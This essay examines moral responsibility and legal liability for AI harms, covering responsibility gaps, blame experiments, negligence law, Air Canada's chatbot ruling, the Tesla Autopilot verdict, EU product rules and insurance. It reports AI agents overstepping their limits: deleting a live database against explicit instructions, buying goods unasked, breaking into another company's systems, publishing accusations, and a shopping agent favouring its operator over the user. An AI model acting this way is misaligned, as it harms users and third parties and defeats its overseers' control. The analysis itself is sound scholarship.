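Jiao and colleagues describe two cases that show what an ordinary benchmark can miss. In the first, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Developers usually test replies one at a time, but a long relationship can do harm even if every reply would pass. In the second, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a technical failure, but the paper describes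 the error itself as ordinary. It became serious because no person had to confirm the alert before the police responded. A benchmark could measure how often the detector makes such mistakes, but it would not test the school's procedure.

Jiao and colleagues did not run benchmarks on the systems in their collection, so they cannot say how many of these incidents better tests would have predicted. Developers could test for some of them, for instance by simulating a month of conversation with a lonely teenager, but testing the school's alarm would require the school to take part.

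## Who is morally responsible

An investigator with perfect logs could reconstruct every step of the refill error and still not know who is responsible for it. The patient might hold the pharmacist responsible, while the pharmacist's employer might hold the hospital responsible. Both could be right, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four senses of responsibility

People use "responsible" in at least four ways:

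- Causing harm: the harm would not have happened without something the person did or failed to do.
- Being blameworthy: the person did wrong without a good excuse, so resentment or punishment would be fair.
- Owing an explanation: the person should tell those affected what happened and why.
- Owing repair: the person should put things right, for example by paying for treatment or changing the system.

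A person can be responsible in some of these senses and not in others. If the only risk was a mild rash and a patient gets one, the pharmacist who skipped his question helped cause it but did nothing wrong. He still owes the patient an explanation, and the pharmacy may owe her a refund. Conversely, a manager who ignores a year of complaints is blameworthy even if, by luck, no patient falls ill.

### Control and knowledge

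Philosophers usually blame people only if they had control and knowledge. According to Matthias in *The responsibility gap*, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the technician had too little control to deserve blame. Nobody else deserves it either, so society bears the loss.

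People often plead ignorance or lack of choice when they don't deserve to be excused. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials who say they had no choice usually had options but disliked all of them.

The pharmacist did not know about the antibiotic, so his blame depends on whether he should have found out. If his employer allows him ten seconds for each draft, he can't ask the patient without falling behind. He could still choose to ask, but much of the blame shifts to whoever set the pace.

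### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If someone burns down a house with a candle, the fault lies with that person, but if the candle explodes, it lies with the manufacturer. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
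2. A machine that learns during use changes in response to its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. More and more often, nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has better information than people do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
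5. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unfair to blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a great deal. The lift has to learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen this one.

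The weakest part of the argument is its requirement that people be able to predict the specific error. The pharmacist could not have predicted that this patient's record would lack clarithromycin, but any pharmacist can predict that some records will be incomplete. Likewise, someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not foresee that it will delete the one file with the credentials, but the agent's developer knows that agents sometimes delete too much. Matthias replies in a note that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. Yet we blame a driver for speeding past a school even if the driver could not have predicted which child would step out. Thompson applies the same standard to executives, who need only have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

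The premise about learning does not fit the refill. The record was surprising, but the assistant drafted exactly what its developer would have expected from it. The premise fits an agent better, even one whose model stays fixed between updates, because what the agent does depends on the files it finds and the results its tools return. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to agents and notes that no user, developer or deployer completely controls them, which makes it hard to blame one individual. But complete control is a demanding standard that employers don't meet with their own staff, and difficulty in blaming one person is no reason not to blame several.

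Supervision was possible in the pharmacy because the pharmacist was there. In Matthias's lung-cancer example, requiring an expert to check the software would defeat its purpose, since it is meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. A coding agent that deletes a database in nine seconds is also too fast for anyone to stop, but the company could have controlled it earlier, when it chose the agent's permissions.

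That choice also weakens the claim that society must accept the risk. A pharmacy can use the assistant and still ask its customers about new drugs, and a company can use an agent that has no power to delete live data. The argument is strongest for systems like the lift, whose usefulness depends on freedom to make mistakes. In cases like the refill and the deleted files, we can usually trace blame to an earlier human decision about how to use the system.

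### Replies to the gap

Many critics therefore say that people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable system take on the risk. Matthias partly agrees, since the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without adequate warnings, but considers this separate from blame for the particular error. The distinction has some merit. If two companies give their agents the same dangerously broad permissions and only one loses its database, it is hard to say why that company deserves more blame for the same mistake. But the same puzzle arises when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody, and few people conclude that nobody is to blame for the death.

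Others would assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), surveying the debate, mentions Goetze's proposal for vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for something they are closely connected to. A parent who has done nothing wrong might still apologise and pay for a window their child broke. A pharmacy chain could similarly promise to answer for any harm from its assistant's drafts, which would give an injured patient someone to turn to for an explanation and compensation. A careful chain still wouldn't be blameworthy, so the promise would fill the gap in only some senses of responsibility.

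A third group doubts that occasional gaps in blame matter much. Simpson and Müller point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept the same from AI if it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if its failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable but find the comparison too simple. It assumes that we can say what reasonable care is with AI, as we can with bridges, but much of the dispute is about what reasonable care with AI requires.

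The reply works for the pharmacist and the rash because the downsides of asking and of not asking are both fairly clear. It works less well for a new agent whose mistakes nobody has measured yet.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. All four can occur even if a system does not learn.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with refills |
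|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but a patient was harmed |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own decisions to one another | The pharmacist cannot tell the patient why the software flagged no danger |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to citizens | A public health service relies on a contractor that keeps its software secret |
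| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Managers regard missing drugs as the hospital's problem |

The British visa cancellations show why public accountability needs its own category. Even if a minister had accepted the blame, a student accused of cheating would still have needed to know how anyone had reached that conclusion.

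A gap in active responsibility exists before anyone is hurt, so closing it can prevent harm as well as distribute blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an IT manager who sincerely believes that the company's products help people and that reducing their side effects is someone else's job. More explainable software would not change this manager's mind, and stricter liability law might not either. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and the people in it can do their part. This is more an aim than a method, but it would at least rule out giving a pharmacist only ten seconds to review each draft.

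### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of assigning blame predates AI. Thompson (1980) observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

In the case of the scanned hospital letter, the administrator who agreed to send scans, the programmer who wrote the import software, the developer of the assistant and the manager who bought it each did something ordinary, and none of them knew enough to see the danger. Blaming only the pharmacist would be unfair, but nobody would have a reason to change "the system" if it alone were blamed.

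Thompson responds by examining individuals more carefully before concluding that none of them is responsible. One common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, in the absence of any other act sufficient for the harm, the harm would not have happened without it. If two managers each had the power to cancel the on-screen reminder and both did, neither is excused because the other did too.

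Thompson accepts that, after a large disaster, all the individual faults together may still seem small beside the damage. In that case, Thompson would appoint someone to watch for flaws in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the flaws remain. At the pharmacy, this person would have to make sure that hospital prescriptions reach the record. A similar appointment helped the teams of AI agents affected by diffused responsibility.

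An overseer needs both independence and inside knowledge, but these tend to conflict because people learn most about an organisation from colleagues they have come to like. Investigators also have reasons to avoid naming anyone. The 9/11 Commission declined to assign individual blame, and one of its leaders later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

### The moral crumple zone

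People sometimes blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human, even one who had little control, protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

Elish's most detailed case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane entered a mode without its usual stall protection. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, which made the wings lose lift. The remedy was to push the nose down, but two pilots were working the controls against each other, and the design let neither pilot feel what the other was doing.

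The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The official report blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's responses, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Elish also criticises the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, however unprepared the pilot is, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

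Elish does not deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but objects that they received nearly all the blame for a failure they shared with designers, managers and regulators. The same thing began to happen after the Uber crash in 2018. Within days, a police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, while refusing to rule out charges against the backup driver. Investigators did not report the disabled brake and the software's errors until two months later.

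Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators could not have known about the malfunction and that the story became public only after months of inquiry. People are more likely to blame an operator when the news breaks immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to act. The pharmacist would fit this description, particularly if his employer set the ten-second pace and then pointed to his approval.

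### How people assign blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people assign responsibility when a human works with an AI. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when both were human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which seems to explain the difference.

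Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had clearly made a choice. In one scenario, a user asked an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. In another experiment, adding the developer to the scenario lowered participants' ratings of how much the user had caused the harm, but not of how much the AI had.

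The two sets of results are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have chosen the harmful act. If so, they would probably blame the pharmacist, because his approval looks like a choice. They may have more sympathy for a user whose agent deletes the wrong files.

But a victim can't collect compensation from an AI, so it matters who gets the AI's share of the blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories of accidental harm, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each person judged two stories, and 36% blamed the AI itself in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

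Three participants began with the same division for a leaked manuscript, then changed it in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of the AI's blame to the victim or the user. Only 26 moved more than a proportional increase would explain, so the evidence for a strong tendency to blame victims is modest. The participants were also paid online volunteers with university degrees, not real jurors who had discussed a case.

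Even the proportional increase may be unfair, depending on who should answer for the AI. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments that the deployer should, without fully committing to them. A company usually answers for its employees' mistakes, so it should not escape responsibility by replacing an employee with an agent. It can also insure itself and spread the cost among its customers. These arguments are persuasive about who should repair the harm, but less so about who is to blame, since the deployer may have been careful and the user careless.

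### Dividing responsibility between user, deployer and developer

To divide responsibility fairly, one can ask who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply, and who gained from the risk. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent deletes the company's live database using an access token with broad permissions:

| | What they could foresee | Their cheapest precaution | What they gained |
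|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (user) | That the request was vague, but perhaps not what the token allowed | Naming the practice copy in the request | Some time saved |
| Company (deployer) | That a broad token put live data at risk | A narrower token and a separate backup | Cheaper maintenance |
| Developer | How often its agents overstep across all its customers | Blocking large deletions by default | Income from every customer |

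The engineer is least responsible for the loss. Choosing between the company and the developer is harder, because the company knew its own data but the developer could have protected every customer at once. A safer default that takes 200 hours to build and serves 100,000 customers takes about seven seconds of work per customer, and few customers could protect themselves that quickly. If a company then switched off the default to save time, it would take on most of the responsibility.

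To be blamed for a harm, a person must have had reason to foresee it as well as an easy way to prevent it. The patient could have prevented the refill error by taking five seconds to mention her antibiotic. But she had no reason to suspect that the pharmacy didn't know about it, and nobody had told her that software was drafting her prescriptions. The pharmacist and the chain might share the blame at first, but the chain would deserve most of it once its managers had read the complaints and rejected the reminder.

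Benefiting from an AI system is a better reason to owe repair for the harm it causes than to be blamed for that harm. A pharmacy chain that took every sensible precaution may have done nothing wrong, but it kept the savings from faster refills while its patients bore the risk. It seems fair to use some of those savings to pay for the harm. The argument is weaker for a volunteer who gives software away and gains nothing, even if the volunteer could have foreseen the danger.

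### Whether an AI system could answer for harm

An AI system can cause harm and produce an explanation for it, though not always a reliable one. People disagree more about whether it could also deserve blame or have a duty to repair the harm.

The case for holding AI agents themselves responsible starts with a comparison to organisations. Thompson argues that society can fine and condemn organisations without first deciding whether they are moral agents. An AI agent with its own money or insurance could likewise compensate a victim, which might be useful if no owner remained to do so. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective, and gives the example of an AI that people trust to settle disputes. People could keep relying on it after its owner is gone.

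Opponents of holding AI agents responsible can reply that fines influence organisations because their members lose money or standing. A fine on an agent would fall on whoever funded it, and a company could limit its losses by giving risky work to an agent with very little money. Punishing an agent would make sense only if it could understand why it was being punished. A developer can retrain the agent, but that is more like repairing it than holding it accountable.

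Even if some future model could deserve blame, ignorance would often excuse it in cases like these. A model that could not tell that its user wanted to keep a file would be at fault for deleting it only if it should have realised that it needed to ask.

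## Who is liable in law

A court can order a company to pay for harm even if nobody there deserves moral blame. It can also refuse compensation for plain carelessness if the victim cannot prove that the carelessness made a difference. The rules vary between countries and between American states, but someone hurt by an AI system usually has four routes to compensation. For the patient whose refill clashed with her antibiotic, they might look like this:

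| Route | What the claimant must prove | The patient's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused the harm | The pharmacist should have asked about new drugs |
| Product defect | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The assistant should have prompted him to ask |
| Responsibility for an agent | Someone who did wrong was acting for the defendant | The chain answers for its pharmacist |
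| Contract | The defendant broke a promise, which caused a loss | The chain promised to check for interactions |

Lawyers divide product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of a program. A design defect is present in every copy, and a warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. Copies of software are normally identical, so disputes about AI mostly concern design and warnings.

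None of the four routes requires intent to harm. A well-meaning user and a well-behaved model therefore don't rule out a claim, but they can make it harder to prove.

### How much care is reasonable

Californian law makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care, except so far as the victims brought the injuries on themselves, according to a California Legislature analysis. To decide how much care is enough, American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due if

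B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the chance of the loss it would avert, and L is the size of that loss. Suppose a separate backup costs a company $200 a year and averts a 1% yearly chance of losing data worth $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so a company that does without the backup is negligent. The backup would be worth buying at any chance above 0.2%.

The test is harder to apply when either of two parties could have prevented the loss. If the company had a backup, its cloud host could argue that delaying deletions by a day would add almost no protection, and if the host delayed deletions, the company could argue the same about a backup. When neither took its precaution, both precautions were worth taking, and a court can find both negligent.

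### Foreseeability and causation

P is the probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. Without reliable figures on how often agents delete live databases, one side can argue for 1% and the other for 0.1%, and reasonable care requires the backup at the first estimate but not at the second. Publicity also changes what a reasonable person would estimate. A company that lost its data to an agent in 2024 could plausibly say it was surprised, but that excuse is much weaker after the reports of 2025 and 2026.

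Who is liable also depends on how a court describes the event. It is easy to foresee that an agent might delete something important, but much harder to foresee that it would meet a login problem, find a token meant for another purpose and delete a storage volume. Defendants will therefore prefer the detailed description, while claimants will prefer the general one.

Claimants must usually also show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a warning and 100 customers lose data. The warning would have prevented 30 of the losses, but nobody can tell which. Each customer can show only a 30% chance that the warning would have helped, so all 100 claims fail, even though the omission caused 30 losses. If the warning would have prevented 60, all 100 claims could succeed.

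Human inattention makes this problem worse. Since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, a developer whose agent never asked for permission could argue that the user would probably have said yes. Similarly, the developer of the pharmacy assistant could argue that the pharmacist never questioned customers even before using it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay.

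The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

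The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the reply, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and received the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

Reasonable reliance is roughly the legal opposite of over-reliance, and whether reliance is reasonable depends on the person. A grieving customer can reasonably trust an airline's account of its own fares, but a lawyer who copies case citations from a chatbot into a court filing would have much more trouble showing that the reliance was reasonable, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

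The ruling is weak authority for other cases. It doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline relied on its contract terms but did not give them to the tribunal, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might at least have shown what it did to keep the answers accurate.

### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he was looking for it, the car went through an intersection at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

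In August 2025 a jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints, puts the award against Tesla at $242.57 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages. The remaining $42.57 million is 33% of $129 million, so Tesla owed compensation only for its own share. McGee had already settled with the victims.

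One of the main arguments was that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. Tesla had said its automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads with a central divider, according to an order on expert evidence by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). This road had cross traffic and no divider. The victims' expert pointed out that the car could identify its location and the type of road, and that at least two other manufacturers had restricted where their systems worked. The expert reasoned that McGee would probably have paid more attention if he had been driving manually.

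The judge let the jury hear this opinion because the expert needed to show only that the defect more likely than not caused the crash. But she excluded his view that Tesla had trained its customers too little, because he had not explained what further training would have reduced the risk. Claimants therefore have a better chance if they can name a safeguard and show how it would have changed what happened.

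The case resembles that of the pharmacy branch opposite a hospital. In both, people use a system in a setting it was not designed for, and its developer may be able to detect this. If the assistant's developer could see that half of a branch's customers had just left hospital, a lawyer could argue that the developer should have warned the pharmacy chain.

In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Florida's attorney general supports the appeal, according to Electrek. A state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

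In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue against the verdict. They say that no car in 2019 would have prevented this crash and that drivers don't need a warning about looking for a phone while driving. They also say that automatic braking for objects outside the lane, another feature the victims said was missing, might make cars brake for nothing and cause other collisions. The groups fear that a manufacturer that adds one safety feature will have to pay for leaving out others, and so will add none.

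The objection about braking is stronger than any objection to restricting Autopilot by location, because Tesla's cars already had the information needed for such a restriction. The point about obvious danger is incomplete, because drivers who know that it is dangerous to look away from the road may not realise how much a reliable assistant tempts them to do it. The worry about innovation is reasonable if such systems prevent more crashes than they cause, which this verdict did not decide.

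The victims here were bystanders, but Marquette's article notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing in most states. The law can therefore provide generous compensation to people hurt by someone else's over-reliance but none to the person who over-relied.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

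Courts have long dealt with people who exceed their authority when acting for others. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that a human agent has the authority that the principal (the person giving the instructions) states, plus whatever the agent can reasonably understand as necessary for the task. For example, an agent told to send a document overnight for up to $100 may choose the courier, but an agent who spends $150 without authority owes the principal the extra $50.

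A software agent has no money and cannot be deterred by a penalty, so the user, the deployer or the developer has to cover the loss. OpenAI's agent once bought eggs for a journalist who had asked it only to find some. A human assistant who did that might have had to repay him. But a seller who reasonably believes that a buyer authorised a purchase can usually hold the buyer to it.

Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and a shopping agent finds it at $425 and $450. The agent buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach this duty. The paper warns that the user of a software agent may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

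Employers are usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but not always for what employees do for their own purposes. If courts extended that exception to software, a company could avoid liability when its AI agent went beyond its assigned task.

California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. For example, a company whose agent deletes a customer's files can't defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected the deletion.

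### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, so victims of defective software do not have to prove that its developer was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business. It will apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026.

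A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning, and how products that people are likely to connect to it will affect it. The last factor could help a claimant when every part works as specified. The patient, for example, could argue that the assistant's developer should have expected some import programs to skip scanned letters.

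The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include an agent's logs. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, but that would not help the patient, because the assistant drafted her refill correctly from the record.

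The claimant might do better with a presumption for technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. The pharmacist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes her, but her own fault could.

One defence lets developers escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under their control. Countries may restrict this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). When the law firm checked in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve other countries had drafts.

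Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. Assuming in each case that the software was defective, the results would be:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The patient's muscle damage | Yes, as personal injury |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, as private data |
| A law professor's lecture notes | Probably not, as professional data |
| A company's customer database | No, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
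| A barista's lost shifts, or a job applicant's rejections | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore covers physical injuries much better than harms from deleted business data, unstable work schedules or shared hiring software. It is also aimed at manufacturers and suppliers, so a pharmacy chain that installs an unmodified assistant in the wrong branch would not be liable under it. A patient suing the chain would normally have to prove fault under national law.

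The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have given claimants access to evidence and, under some conditions, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so victims of integration harm must rely on each country's rules.

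### Strict liability and objective standards

Several American proposals would extend developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by one Democratic and one Republican senator, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, another draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

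The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, has written a model law that goes further by making developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A second model bill from the institute would treat those AI models as products and allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. That company must then recover the others' shares itself. If this rule had applied in the Tesla case, Tesla might have owed all $129 million in compensation.

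Strict liability makes the most difference when a risk was reasonable. Suppose a precaution costs $1,500 and would avert a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so a developer that skips the precaution is not negligent, and the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability the developer would still skip the precaution, but it would compensate the victim and could spread the cost among its customers. Strict liability would therefore fill part of the responsibility gap.

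One objection to strict liability is that customers might become careless if the developer always pays. A company has less reason to spend $200 on a backup if somebody else will cover the $100,000. Lawmakers could reduce the payment when the customer was careless, but the parties would then have to argue about negligence again. Strict liability also still requires proof of causation, so the pharmacy assistant's developer could argue that the missing record caused the harm.

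In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a different change. They would judge the conduct of AI systems by objective standards, such as whether it was reasonable, and hold the people and companies behind the systems responsible. Some legal claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If a car dealer's chatbot wrongly tells a buyer that a car has never been in a crash, and nobody at the dealership knew of the statement, the buyer may be unable to prove fraud. Under the proposal, a dealer would gain no advantage by replacing a salesperson with software that has no intentions.

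Comparing an AI agent's conduct with an external standard would spare courts from deciding what the model could detect, but they would still have to choose the standard. A careful human might notice that a file called "old" holds the only copy of a password, while most agents on the market might not. If courts used the average agent as the standard, they could accept a fault common to the whole industry as reasonable.

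### Compulsory insurance and safe harbours

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims get paid even if the driver at fault has no money. Lawmakers could require the same of companies that deploy AI agents. Insurers might then charge less for an agent that cannot delete live data, which would reward companies for taking precautions before anything went wrong.

Insurers would find this risk harder to price than car crashes, because agents that share a model can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, almost always between 900 and 1,100, costing about $100 million in total. But if one faulty update caused that loss at every company, the claims would come to $10 billion. Governments might have to cover the most extreme losses,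 or insurers might limit how many customers they accept who use the same model.

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would shield developers that disclosed information about their models' training and specifications. Such a rule would make costs more predictable and might persuade companies to publish more. However, a developer can describe its model fully and still ship an agent with dangerous default permissions. A safe harbour would do more about files deleted by an agent if its conditions addressed deletion itself, for example by requiring that customers be able to undo it for two days.

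### Contract terms and gaps in insurance

Businesses often agree in advance who will bear a loss. Suppose a company pays $2,400 a year for an agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the agent destroys data worth $100,000, the company can recover at most $2,400, even if it proves that the developer was careless.

Such a limit also changes who has a reason to prevent the loss. With a 1% chance of the loss, the developer expects to pay $24, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 on a safeguard. The customer expects to bear the other $976 and should buy the backup. This can work well if the customer knows the risk and can reduce it, but it works badly if only the developer can reduce it, for instance because the safeguard has to be built into the agent.

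Under the new directive, European companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. The Future of Life Institute's model law would bar liability waivers and forced arbitration (private hearings in place of a court), and would void contracts that make others cover the developer's liability. A contract between a pharmacy chain and a software company does not normally bind the patient, who never signed it.

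Insurance can also leave gaps. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber, and technology errors and omissions policies for exclusions before the European rules apply. A company could hold all three and still have no cover for an agent's mistake. The product liability policy might pay for injuries but not lost data. The cyber policy might pay only if there was an intruder, and an agent that deletes a database with a valid token is not an intruder in the ordinary sense. The errors and omissions policy might exclude automated decisions.

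### Tracing an agent to its owner

To sue, victims have to know who is responsible for the agent. That is easy if the agent belongs to the victim's own pharmacy, but much harder if an unknown agent floods a website with requests. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, the victim can see what the agent did but not who runs it, while the company that hosts the model has the account records but cannot see what happened outside its systems. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the source became clear only after the two companies connected their separate investigations.

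Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match the two sets of evidence. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive code where the agent will read it, for example "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message. The agent passes the text to its model, and the hosting company searches its logs for the code within a short time window to identify the account behind the agent. In tests where the owner was not trying to hide, detection was nearly perfect.

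After the volunteer rejected a contributor that turned out to be an agent, the agent published accusations against him. The method could have helped him if the agent was still reading the project's messages. It cannot trace an agent that acts once and stops. It also depends on the hosting company keeping logs and cooperating, and it doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. Even when it works, it identifies an account holder, who may not be the party legally at fault.

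### Who would pay for the PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS case, everyone knows whose agent it was. The deletion also disrupted the company's car-rental customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* record. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. PocketOS could make a case against three companies:

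| Company | Argument against it | Its likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, which makes the agent | The agent should have asked before it deleted a storage volume | PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach |
| Anthropic, which makes the model | The model disregarded an instruction | Cursor decides what its agent can do |
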